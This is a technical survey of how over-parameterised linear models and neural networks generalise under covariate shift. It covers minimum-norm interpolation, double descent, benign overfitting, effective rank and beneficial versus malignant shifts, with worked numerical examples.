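# Generalisation of over-parameterised models under distribution shift: model complexity, sample size and regularisation

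## Fitting the training data exactly and being tested on different data

An over-parameterised model has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Many settings of its parameters fit the training data equally well, and the training method determines which one the model ends up with. Neural networks are often over-parameterised. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also count large language models during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset.

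People routinely apply such models to data that differs from the training data, such as images from another camera, patients of another hospital, or text from a later year. The error on this data can be far larger than the error on new examples from the training distribution. How much larger depends on the number of parameters, the number of training examples, any added penalty, and the solution the optimiser moves toward. Researchers can compute this dependence most fully for linear regression, and most of the basic concepts come from that setting.

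### Three kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the population from which the training examples are drawn, and the test distribution is the population on which the model is evaluated. Many papers call them source and target. In-distribution error is the average error on new examples from the training distribution, and shifted error is the average error on examples from a different test distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. This definition is too broad to prove theorems about, so researchers divide shifts into narrower types.

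Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting a man's weight from his height, with training data from one country and test data from another where men are generally taller. A man of a given height has the same expected weight in both countries.

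If men in the second country were also heavier at the same height, the relation between input and label would have changed, and a model that had learned the training relation perfectly would still be wrong. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, include a separate term for this change in their error formula for linear models. The term is the squared difference between the true weights of the two populations, with each direction weighted by its variance in the test data. It does not depend on the sample size or the training method, so more data from the training population cannot reduce it.

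The mix of subgroups can also change. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of scans from a large hospital and 30% of scans from a small one, and the large hospital accounts for 95% of the training population. The in-distribution error is 3.4%. On a population split evenly between the hospitals, the error rises to 16%, although nothing has changed within either hospital. The worst-group error, which is the highest error on any subgroup, is 30% in both populations. If the same labelling rule applies at both hospitals, the change in mix is a covariate shift. If the rules differ and a scan does not show which hospital it came from, the change also alters the relation between input and label in the pooled population.

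Most of the theory concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. A model that had learned the true relation would lose no accuracy under this shift, so any loss comes from what the model failed to learn in training.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the test error open

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. A rule that names the correct animal fits these photographs, but so does a rule that names the correct animal when the pixel is red and the other animal when it is not. The two rules agree on every training image and are nearly equally easy to represent in a network, yet they give opposite answers on a photograph with a yellow pixel. This is a modern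 form of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue thereafter, and observed that every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue.

Aaronson and his co-authors conclude that success on the test distribution depends on which rule the learning algorithm selects by default, even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of candidate rules are all fixed. This conclusion holds well beyond cats and dogs. The default is hard to describe for a deep network, but it has a formula for a linear model.

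### Linear regression with more weights than examples

A training set has n examples, each with p input features, where p is larger than n. The matrix X holds the inputs, one row per example, and the vector y holds the labels. A linear model with weight vector w predicts the label of an input x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including any noise, so that Xw = y. This system has more unknowns (p) than equations (n), so it normally has infinitely many solutions.

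The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution whose weight vector is shortest. When the n inputs are linearly independent it equals

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Ridge regression gives up the exact fit. It minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the squared length of w, and its solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero this turns into the minimum-norm interpolator, which is why many authors call that fit "ridgeless" regression.

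Explicit regularisation is a restriction that the practitioner adds on purpose, such as a ridge penalty or keeping only a few principal components of the inputs. Implicit regularisation is a tendency toward some solutions over others that comes from the data, the architecture or the optimiser, with no added penalty. The standard example is gradient descent on least squares, which converges to the minimum-norm interpolator when started from zero, a result that *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) cites as well known.

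The gradient of half the squared training error is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. An optimiser that starts at w = 0 and only adds such sums can therefore reach only vectors of the form w = Xᵀa. With a small enough step size the training error goes to zero, so the limit satisfies XXᵀa = y, and solving for a gives the minimum-norm formula. This w is the shortest interpolator because any other equals w + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every training input and hence to w, so by Pythagoras the squared length of w + v is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². The result depends on the starting point, because gradient descent never changes the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs, and that part remains in the final model.

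### One training example and two test distributions

The smallest useful case has one training example and two features. Let the input be (2, 1) and the true weights (1, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the label. Without noise, the label is 2. A weight vector (a, b) fits this example exactly if 2a + b = 2. The true weights satisfy this equation, and so does (0, 2), which puts all the weight on the irrelevant feature.

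The minimum-norm formula gives (2, 1) × 2/5 = (0.8, 0.4). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 approaches this solution through (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.35), all multiples of the single training input. The solution has a squared length of 0.8, compared with 1 for the true weights, because it spreads the weight across both features.

Now test this model on inputs whose two features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and have variances s1 and s2. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by −0.2 and 0.4, so the mean squared error is

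0.04 s1 + 0.16 s2.

With variances (1, 0.1) this is 0.056. With variances (1, 1) it is 0.20, more than three and a half times as much. The rule that generates the labels is the same in both cases, so the change of population is a pure covariate shift. The fitted weights are also the same. Their mistake on the second feature adds little error while that feature barely varies, and a good deal once it varies as much as the first. The training example contains no information about how much the second feature will vary later, so nobody could have told from it which of the two errors to expect.

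### Bias, variance and double descent

The error of 0.056 arises without label noise, which adds a separate contribution. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020; journal version 2023) separates the two using the fact that the fitted weights depend linearly on y. The fit to noisy labels is therefore the sum of a fit to the noise-free labels and a fit to the noise alone. Bias is the error of the noise-free fit. It arises because n inputs do not span all p directions and because a penalty shrinks the weights. Variance is the error from fitting the noise. In the one-example case, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²(0.16 s1 + 0.04 s2) to the expected error. This is 0.164σ² for test variances (1, 0.1) and 0.20σ² for (1, 1), so here the shift increases the bias much more than the variance.

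Statistics textbooks used to teach that as a model grows, test error follows a U-shaped curve, first falling as bias decreases and then rising as variance increases. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U is only the left part of a longer curve. They trained random feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer, on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When several fits were exact, they chose the one with the shortest coefficient vector. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit the data. At that point it had no predictive ability as a classifier. Beyond the threshold, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern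 double descent. In an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was near 40,000 parameters because the network had to fit ten class outputs for each example.

The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y explains the peak. When p is close to n, the matrix XXᵀ is nearly singular, so its inverse turns small amounts of noise into very large weights. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, the expected variance, in units of the noise variance, is exactly p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. With 100 examples, that is about 1 at 50 features, 10 at 90 features, 11 at 110 features and 0.11 at 1,000. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the double-descent curve precisely for linear models and for one-layer random features.

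Belkin and his co-authors explain the second descent by the length of the weights. A larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, and the shortest weights that do so can be shorter than any that achieve an exact fit in a smaller model. In one illustration, a model with 40 random features passes through ten points using weights with a rescaled length of about 695. With 4,000 features, the length drops to about 159 and the curve between the points looks much smoother.

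*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to variance, treats it as fully compatible with the bias-variance split, and notes that it does not imply that larger models always generalise better. An experiment in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) is consistent with the variance explanation. It used convolutional image classifiers of varying width, trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels mixed in. Single networks showed the double-descent peak. With 20% label noise, averaging the predictions of eight runs of a randomised version of gradient descent removed the peak from the test loss, as one would expect if the peak consists of noise that differs from run to run.

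The peak also requires training to convergence without a penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) states that the peak should not be expected with early stopping and generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. It adds that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no complete theory for nonlinear deep networks. It seems safest to treat double descent as a property of unpenalised fits near the threshold.

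### When fitting the noise does no harm

A model can have small variance and still predict badly. Suppose the features have equal variance in all p directions, and p is much larger than the number of training examples, n. Tsigler and Bartlett calculate that the variance of the fitted model is then about n/p, but that the model also retains only a fraction n/p of the signal. With 100 examples and 10,000 features, noise adds almost no error, but the model loses 99% of the signal and so predicts roughly zero away from the training points.

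They illustrate the solution by fitting 60 noisy samples of the curve cos(3x) with cosines of increasing frequency. Three cosines give the best of the ordinary fits, and fifty overfit badly. Two thousand equally weighted cosines give a curve that passes through every point but returns to zero in between. If the weights instead fall with frequency, the low frequencies recover the true curve and the high ones absorb the noise, so the predictions are good even though the fit is exact.

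Benign overfitting is the name for this outcome: interpolation of noisy labels with an excess error that still goes to zero as the data grow. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, worked out when it happens for the minimum-norm interpolator. Order the directions of the input space by their variance in the training distribution, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. Call the first k of them major directions and the rest minor directions. The effective rank of the minor directions is

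R_k = (sum of vᵢ over i > k)² / (sum of vᵢ² over i > k).

The effective rank measures how many minor directions have comparable variance. Ten thousand directions of equal variance have an effective rank of 10,000. If one of them has a thousand times the variance of each of the others, the effective rank falls to about 120, and it would make more sense to count that direction as major.

The cut between major and minor cannot go just anywhere. Bartlett and colleagues take the smallest k for which the total variance of the minor directions, divided by the largest single one among them, exceeds a constant multiple of n. If no such k exists, or if it is itself comparable to n, the excess error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance. Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors and in units of its own variance, an amount

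k/n + n/R_k.

The lower bound has the same form, so the formula gives the true order of magnitude. The term k/n is the error from estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/R_k is the error from storing the leftover noise in the minor directions, and it is small when those directions greatly outnumber the examples. With 1,000 examples, 10 major directions and an effective rank of 100,000, each term is 0.01. If the effective rank falls to 10,000, the second term rises to 0.1.

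### Why many small directions act like a ridge penalty

An interpolator can fit all the noise without having extreme weights on the major directions, because of a trade-off in the minimum-norm criterion. Any fixed weights u on the major directions leave a residual on each training example, and the minor directions must make up exactly that residual for the model to interpolate. When the minor directions are numerous and similar in size, the minor parts of any two training inputs are almost perpendicular. Each example's residual can then be fitted along its own direction with almost no effect on the fit to the others.

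Storage costs length, however. Write T for the sum of the minor variances. The minor part of each input has squared length close to T, so the shortest minor weights that deliver all the residuals have squared length of about (sum of squared residuals)/T. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore makes

(squared length of u) + (sum of squared residuals)/T

as small as possible. Multiply by T and this is the objective of ridge regression on the major directions, with a penalty of strength T. If the practitioner adds an explicit penalty λ, the two simply add up, and Tsigler and Bartlett show that the major weights behave as if under a penalty of λ + T.

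The bias comes from both the major and the minor directions. In the major directions, the fit shrinks the signal as a ridge penalty of size T would, which adds little bias if T is small compared with n times the major variances. In the minor directions, it recovers almost none of the signal, so nearly all of it becomes error. Benign overfitting therefore requires the signal to lie mostly in the major directions.

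These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and his co-authors consider a fixed, infinite-dimensional distribution whose variances fall as a power of the index times a power of its logarithm. They find that overfitting is benign only when the power of the index is exactly −1 and the logarithmic factor falls just fast enough to keep the sum of the variances finite. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. Overfitting can then be benign even if the variances decay very rapidly, provided every direction also has a small, equal amount of extra variance. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can also lead to very different outcomes when the interpolator minimises the sum of absolute weights instead of the squared length.

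It is less clear how far this carries over to neural networks. Gradient descent on a very wide network behaves almost like linear regression in a space of enormous dimension, but Bartlett and colleagues' theorem assumes independent input components, which that space does not have. Mallinar and colleagues cite later work that found overfitting was not benign in many practical settings. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a related result without the linear approximation. They track a network's outputs on the training set during training and show that any error left in output directions along which training made no progress does not affect test predictions. This resembles the result for noise in the minor directions, and it holds while the network's features change.

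The one-example case shows where a model is vulnerable to shift. Noise and lost signal in the minor directions are harmless only as long as the test data also vary little in those directions. Under covariate shift, each direction's contribution to the variance scales with the ratio of its test variance to its training variance.

### Why classical bounds give so little information

Before this line of work, the standard theory of learning under shift relied on bounds that hold for every rule in a class at once. The best known are due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They measure the size of a class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. In the form given in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), the error on the test distribution is, with probability at least 1 −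 δ, no larger than the sum of

- the error on the m training examples;
- a capacity term, √((4/m)(d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ)));
- an estimate, from two samples of size m, of how well rules from the class can tell training inputs from test inputs;
- a capacity term for that estimate, 4√((1/m)(d log(2m/d) + log(4/δ)));
- a constant β, which is small only if some single rule does well on both distributions.

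When d equals m, the two capacity terms add up to about 5.9, even without the small part that depends on δ. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound tells us nothing about the error. With a hundred examples for every unit of VC dimension, the terms still add up to about 1.4, and over-parameterised models have far fewer examples per unit than that. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that a neural network's VC dimension is usually larger than the number of samples. Hao and colleagues describe the bound as growing vacuously with VC dimension, and contrast this with practitioners' repeated experience that larger networks do better on shifted data.

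More data would shrink the capacity terms but not the term that compares the training and test inputs. In the example with the red pixel, a rule that uses only that pixel separates training images from test images perfectly, so this term takes its maximum value. Yet hardly anyone would expect a practical classifier to fail because of one pixel. Aaronson and his co-authors propose a different condition, in which the two distributions need to agree only on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. The number of examples needed then grows with the number of features used, but only logarithmically with the number available. This assumes that the learner chooses rules that use few features.

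Both difficulties come from requiring one bound to cover every rule in the class. In the one-example regression, the weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) all have zero training error. On test features of variance (1, 1), their errors are 0, 0.20 and 5. Any bound that holds for all exact fits must therefore be at least 5, however small the error of the fit that gradient descent selects.

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows that bounds that take the fitted model into account are of limited use for the minimum-norm interpolator, even without shift. Any such bound in a broad family that is valid for enough distributions must be too large by a constant amount on some quite ordinary distribution. The formula k/n + n/R_k avoids this problem because it uses the population variances, which are not available from the fitted model and its training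 error. Under shift, an analysis of this type also needs the variances of the test population.

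## How a change in the inputs alters the error of a linear interpolating model

The error formula from the one-example case extends to any number of examples and directions. Let vᵢ again be the variance of the training inputs in direction i, sᵢ the variance of the test inputs in the same direction, and eᵢ the gap between the fitted weight and the true one. If the directions are uncorrelated in both populations, the expected squared error in excess of the label noise is

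s₁e₁² + s₂e₂² + … + s_p e_p².

The in-distribution error is the same sum with vᵢ in place of sᵢ. A shift therefore multiplies each direction's contribution to the error by exactly sᵢ/vᵢ, whatever the cause of the mistake. Mallinar and colleagues build their analysis on these ratios. Predicting the error after a shift also requires the size of the mistakes in each direction, which can be calculated from the theory of benign overfitting.

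### The cost of fitted noise after a shift

On the k major directions, the interpolator acts much like ordinary regression with k features, so label noise of variance σ² gives the weight on direction i an expected squared error of about σ²/(nvᵢ). The interpolator uses the minor directions to fit the remaining noise. For each minor direction, a training example contributes its component in that direction times its label noise, divided by T, the total variance of the minor directions. The weight is roughly the sum of these n contributions. Because they are independent, the expected square of the sum is about σ²nvᵢ/T².

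Multiplying by sᵢ and adding up gives the variance that Mallinar and colleagues derive, in units of σ² and up to constant factors:

(1/n) Σ sᵢ/vᵢ over i ≤ k, plus (n/T²) Σ sᵢvᵢ over i > k.

When sᵢ = vᵢ, this is the in-distribution formula k/n + n/R_k. The lower bound holds for any training covariance. The upper bound matches the lower bound when T is at least a constant multiple of n times the largest minor variance, which is also the condition that lets the minor directions absorb noise.

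The formula becomes easy to read if the shift multiplies every major variance by one number, α, and every minor variance by another, β. The variance after the shift is then about

α(k/n) + β(n/R_k).

Mallinar and colleagues give looser bounds on the bias. In a major direction, the implicit penalty T removes a fraction (T/n)/(T/n + vᵢ) of the true weight. The lower bound contains the square of this fraction, while the upper bound contains the fraction itself. With n = 1,000, T = 10 and vᵢ = 1, the fraction is about 0.01 and its square about 0.0001. They therefore concentrate on the variance, and argue from simulations that the bias is negligible when the training covariance permits benign overfitting.

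One of those simulations has 500 examples, 4,900 features, randomly chosen true weights and a reported bias below 10⁻¹⁶. That figure can't be right for the set-up described. The examples leave 4,400 directions undetermined, so the model loses about nine-tenths of the squared length of the true weights, which makes the bias roughly 0.003 or more. With noise of variance 1, the formula gives a variance near 0.24, so the bias is still small by comparison, though it would not be at very low noise.

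### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the error on the test population is lower than the in-distribution error, and malignant if it is higher. A beneficial shift sounds odd, but it only requires test inputs that vary less in the directions where the weights are wrong. If α and β are both below 1, the error always falls, and if both are above 1 it always rises. The interesting shifts are those that move the two groups of directions in opposite ways. For these the change in variance is about

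(α − 1)(k/n) + (β − 1)(n/R_k),

and its sign depends on the effective rank.

The table gives the predicted variance for three effective ranks, assuming 1,000 training examples and 10 major directions. The shift doubles the variances of the inputs along the major directions and cuts those along the minor directions to a tenth. The last column gives the predicted variance under the opposite kind of shift.

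| Effective rank R_k | No shift | α = 2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| 90,000 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

At an effective rank R_k of 20,000, noise stored in the minor directions accounts for 0.05 of the in-distribution variance of 0.06. The shift removes nine-tenths of that noise and adds only 0.01 in the major directions, so the error falls. At an effective rank of 1,000,000, the minor directions contribute only 0.001 before the shift, so reducing their contribution has little effect. The contribution from the major directions still doubles, which nearly doubles the total. The two effects cancel at an effective rank of 90,000, where 0.01 = 0.9 × 1,000/R_k.

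Whether a shift is called malignant depends on how two errors of the same model compare, so the label is a poor guide to choosing between models. In the middle column, the shift is beneficial at the lowest effective rank and malignant at the highest, yet the shifted error is 0.025 at the lowest rank and only 0.020 at the highest.

Mallinar and colleagues name the two sides of the crossover using the ratio C = |α − 1|/|1 − β|. A model is mildly over-parameterised if n/R_k is much larger than C(k/n), in which case the minor directions determine whether the shift helps or harms. It is severely over-parameterised if n/R_k is much smaller than C(k/n), and the major directions then determine the effect. Because C depends on α and β, the regime depends on the shift as well as the model. The model with effective rank 20,000 is on the mild side for α = 2 and β = 0.1, where C is 1.1. For α = 11 and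 the same β, C is 11 and the model is on the severe side, so that shift raises its variance from 0.060 to 0.115.

The position of the crossover is uncertain because k/n and n/R_k are accurate only up to the constants in the theorem. A crossover calculated at 90,000 could be at some multiple of that. The existence of the crossover is more certain, because the exact variance is α times the major share plus β times the minor share.

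The model's error can fall even when the total variance of the inputs rises. In the simulation with 4,900 features, 70 major directions have variance 1 and the other 4,830 have variance 0.005. Scaling the major variances by 1.125 and the minor ones by 0.65 raises the total slightly, from 94.2 to 94.4, but the formula predicts an 8% fall in the model's variance, and Mallinar and colleagues observed a lower error. Scaling the major variances by 0.875 and the minor ones by 1.35 lowered the total and raised the error. They contrast these results with an earlier asymptotic analysis of random feature models, in which a larger total variance at test time means a larger error.

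### What a high effective rank protects against

The variance vanishes as the sample grows if α grows more slowly than n/k and β grows more slowly than R_k/n. Only the limit on β involves the effective rank, R_k. With 1,000 examples and an effective rank of 20,000, doubling the variances in the minor directions brings their contribution to 0.1. With an effective rank of 1,000,000, those variances must increase a hundredfold to contribute as much. In the major directions, a tenfold increase brings the contribution to 0.1 in both cases.

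Adding minor directions of similar size spreads the fitted noise across more weights, so its contribution to the error stays small when a shift in the inputs multiplies it by a given factor. The extra directions provide no information about the k major weights. Only more examples or fewer major directions reduce the error in those weights.

The protection also depends on the size of the shift relative to the training variances, which is not visible in the β notation. Suppose the test inputs have the same variance s in every minor direction, however small the training variances were. The minor part of the formula then becomes ns/T, which depends on the total training variance of the minor directions but not on their number. Splitting a fixed T among more directions raises the effective rank, but β = s/vᵢ rises just as fast, so the error does not change. Over-parameterisation therefore helps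 when a sensor's faint background noise doubles, but does not by itself help when the background in the test data becomes as variable as the foreground.

### Simulations and photographs

Mallinar and colleagues first checked the reversal on artificial data with 60 training examples and 10 major directions. The variance in each major direction rose from 1 in training to 2 at test time, and the variance in each minor direction fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. As they added features beyond the interpolation threshold, the shift changed from beneficial to malignant. The approximate formula predicts this crossover at about 330 features. They saw another crossover below the threshold, so the minor directions mattered mainly near the double-descent peak, and the major directions determined the outcome farther away on either side.

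They then fitted minimum-norm interpolators to photographs of dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, each with 3,072 pixel values. The test images came from CIFAR-10C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial corruptions. Blurring, which reduces the variance of the images, lowered the classification error below that on clean images. Added noise, which raises the variance of the minor directions, increased the error.

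With 2,000 training images and correct labels, the excess error was 0.303 on blurred images and 0.467 on noisy ones, which is close to guessing. With 500 images, the excess errors were 0.252 and 0.313 respectively. The gap between the two corruptions shrank from 0.164 to 0.061, which is consistent with a model being less sensitive to the minor directions when it is further from the threshold. Both errors also fell with fewer images because of the double-descent peak.

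A sharper test combined blur and noise, which lowered the major variances and raised the minor ones. This reduced the error in the severe regime and increased it in the mild one, as the theory predicts. By the paper's definition, 500 images is the severe case and 2,000 the mild one, although its discussion of this experiment swaps the labels. Mallinar and colleagues also built the opposite shift by adding noise to the 200 highest-variance directions of blurred images. That shift increased the error in the severe regime and reduced it in the mild one, even though the test images had a larger total variance than the training images.

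These results are encouraging because the photographs violate most of the theorem's assumptions. No linear rule generates the labels, the principal directions of clean and corrupted images differ, and the error is a misclassification rate. Overfitting is also far from benign here, because the effective rank cannot exceed 3,072, which makes n/R_k at least 0.16 with 500 images and 0.65 with 2,000. The experiments support the predicted direction of the changes but provide little evidence about their size.

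### High input dimension and many parameters

In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of input features, p. In a neural network the two can differ, because widening a hidden layer adds parameters without adding input features. Mallinar and colleagues used this difference to ask whether the theory concerns the number of parameters or the number of input features.

The networks had three hidden layers and were trained on 200 noisy examples until the fit was almost exact. The inputs had either 20 or 2,000 dimensions, and the hidden layers were either 512 or 2,048 units wide. Even the smallest network had more than half a million parameters, so all were heavily over-parameterised. The variance of the training inputs fell with the index i as 1/(i ln³(i + 1)), and the test populations used exponents of 4 and 2 on the logarithm instead of 3. The linear theory predicts a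 lower error for the exponent of 4, which gives the minor directions less variance than in training, and a higher error for the exponent of 2, which gives them more.

With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks followed both predictions. With 20, both shifts raised the error, though the one predicted to lower it raised it less. Layer width did not change this pattern. A second experiment used 400 examples, with 200 or 4,000 input dimensions, and scaled the 10 leading variances separately from the rest. Again, a shift was beneficial only when the input dimension exceeded the sample size.

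A standard image classifier behaved like the low-dimensional networks. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11.7 million parameters, fitted the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, including those that the experimenters had flipped at random. It has more than 200 parameters per image, but the training set has 16 images per input dimension. Blur increased its error less than noise did, whereas the same blur had reduced the linear interpolator's error.

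One reason for the divide may be that inputs with 20 dimensions do not have hundreds of low-variance directions for fitting noise. The network has to fit the noise by bending its function between training points, and the input variances do not measure that bending. With 2,000 dimensions and 200 examples, a nearly linear function can fit every example. Mallinar and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent on two-layer networks favours linear decision boundaries when the input dimension is much larger than the sample size. Most practical networks have many parameters but far more examples than input dimensions, so their parameter count alone does not justify applying the classification into beneficial and malignant shifts to them.

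### Test inputs with any covariance

Mallinar and colleagues assume that the training and test populations share the same principal directions, which would rarely hold after a change of camera or hospital. Tang and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any test distribution with finite second moments. This includes a shift in the mean, which adds the square of the mean in each direction to the test variance in that direction. Their Theorem 2 covers ridge regression with any penalty λ, including zero.

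Their bound on the variance, in units of σ² and up to a constant, has two parts:

- k/n times the average of sᵢ/vᵢ over the major directions;
- n/R_k times Σsᵢvᵢ/Σvᵢ² over the minor directions, where the penalty λ now counts towards T in the definition of R_k.

Here sᵢ is the test variance along the i-th training direction, whether or not that is also a principal direction of the test data. When λ = 0, the expression is the same as Mallinar and colleagues' formula. It does not depend on correlations between directions in the test population, so this half of the result does not need the assumption of shared directions.

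The factor for the minor directions explains the paper's most surprising claim, that only the total test variance in these directions matters, not how it is distributed among them. Suppose 10,000 minor directions each have training variance 0.001, for a total of 10, and in the test population one direction has all of this variance and the others have none. That direction has 10,000 times its training variance, yet the factor is exactly 1, because the stored noise is spread so evenly that any single direction holds very little of it. This requires a high effective rank in the training data but not in the test data.

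The bias bound multiplies the in-distribution bias by a sum of two factors. The in-distribution bias is

((λ + T)/n)² Σ wᵢ²/vᵢ over i ≤ k, plus Σ vᵢwᵢ² over i > k,

where wᵢ are the true weights. The first part is the cost of shrinking the major weights, and the second is the signal lost in the minor directions. One factor is the largest ratio of test to training variance along any direction within the major space. It can be much harsher than the average that appears in the variance bound. If one of ten ratios is 100 and the rest are 1, the average is 10.9 and the largest is 100.

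The other factor simplifies to n/(λ + T) times the largest test variance along any minor direction. It measures how strongly the part of the major signal that the model has wrongly stored in minor weights affects the test error. This factor does depend on how concentrated the test variance is. In the case above, with 1,000 examples, it is 0.1 when the variance is spread evenly and 1,000 when it lies in a single direction. The bound allows for the worst direction, but the stored signal spreads over many directions, much as noise does, so the true increase may be far smaller.

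As stated, the bias bound also appears to hold only if the true weights lie almost wholly in the major directions. Suppose instead that they have length 1 and lie wholly in n² minor directions, each with training variance 1/n² and test variance 1, while the major variances do not change. The interpolator then recovers about 1/n of the signal, so its error stays close to 1, but the bound is roughly (1 + n)/n², which goes to zero as n grows. The problem disappears when there is no signal in the minor directions, as in all of Tang and colleagues' simulations.

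Those simulations used 10 major directions with variance 1 and n² minor directions with variance n^(−1.5). Tang and colleagues drew random test covariances and scaled them so that either the major or the minor factor was 5, 25 or 100. Larger shifts produced larger errors, but the error fell in proportion to 1/n in every case. For a minor factor of 100, the formula gives a variance of 110/n, ten times the 11/n without a shift.

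The rate no longer holds when the test data vary strongly in many minor directions at once. Tang and colleagues give an example in which ridge regression does no better than 1/√n whatever the penalty, while regression on the leading principal components still reaches 1/n.

### What the two papers assume

Both papers study a linear relation between inputs and labels, with independent noise and squared error, and assume that the training inputs have light tails. Mallinar and colleagues also assume that the inputs have independent components once each is rescaled to variance 1. The theorem of Tang and colleagues requires the minor parts of the training examples to be nearly perpendicular and similar in length. It also requires a minimum number of examples, which ranges from order k to order k³ depending on the shift and is largest when most of the test variance lies along a single major direction.

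Neither method uses data from the test population. The formulas contain the test population's variances, so someone with unlabelled test inputs could estimate the variance ratios in the major directions and anticipate the added error from them. The ratios in the minor directions are harder to estimate because their sample variances are unreliable when features outnumber examples.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

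Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, help fill the gap left by the emphasis on variance. They derive the exact asymptotic error for data with one strong direction and equal variance in all others. Suppose there are 100 times as many features as examples, the strong direction has 100 times the background variance, and the label depends only on that direction. The implicit penalty then halves the model's weight on that direction. The resulting squared error is a quarter of the signal's variance, or 25 times the background variance.

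Raising the strong variance only in training would reduce this error, and raising it only at test time would increase it. If both rise together, the error first grows and then shrinks, and it becomes negligible only when the ratio of strong to background variance is far above the square of the number of features per example. A direction can therefore stand out from the background and still be too weak for the model to learn properly. Li and Sonthalia also analyse what they call covariate shift, but their version changes how the label depends on the strong direction, and so changes the relation between input and label. The error this adds grows without limit as the strong direction gains variance.

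The effect of a high-variance direction on the error depends heavily on whether its variance is high in both training and test data or only at test time. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) studies changes to a single covariance shared by the training and test data. The model's variance is σ²q/(1 − q), where q is between 0 and 1. Adding k directions of any size changes q by at most 3k/n, because the model learns the new directions from the training data. If one direction's variance instead grows a millionfold only at test time, its contribution to the error also grows a millionfold.

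Imanov and colleagues also construct a change to the training covariance matrix that is vanishingly small relative to the whole matrix but raises the variance term of the error from zero to 0.17σ². The error is sensitive to changes in directions whose input variance vᵢ is near a threshold κ, which solves Σvᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) = n and is close to T/n when overfitting is benign. Directions with variances far above or below κ have almost no influence.

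*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) considers the case where some labelled test (target) data are available. Its method first fits a minimum-norm interpolator to the source data, then chooses the exact fit to the target data that is closest to that interpolator. The target examples determine the weights in the directions they span, and the source model determines them in the remaining directions. The method does not require the source and target data to share principal directions.

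When all features have equal variance, a formula gives the gain from the source data. With 1,000 features, 100 target examples, true weights of squared length 10 and noise of variance 1, the target data alone give an expected error of 9.11. Using 500 source examples that follow the same rule reduces it to 5.51, of which 4.5 is bias and 1.01 is variance. If the source inputs have four times the variance in every direction, the variance contributed by the source noise falls to a quarter and the total error to 4.84, because a larger vᵢ reduces the ratio sᵢ/vᵢ. Kim and colleagues call this a free-lunch shift. In their simulations with randomly misaligned directions, one of three sources made the predictions worse, so they use cross-validation to filter out such sources.

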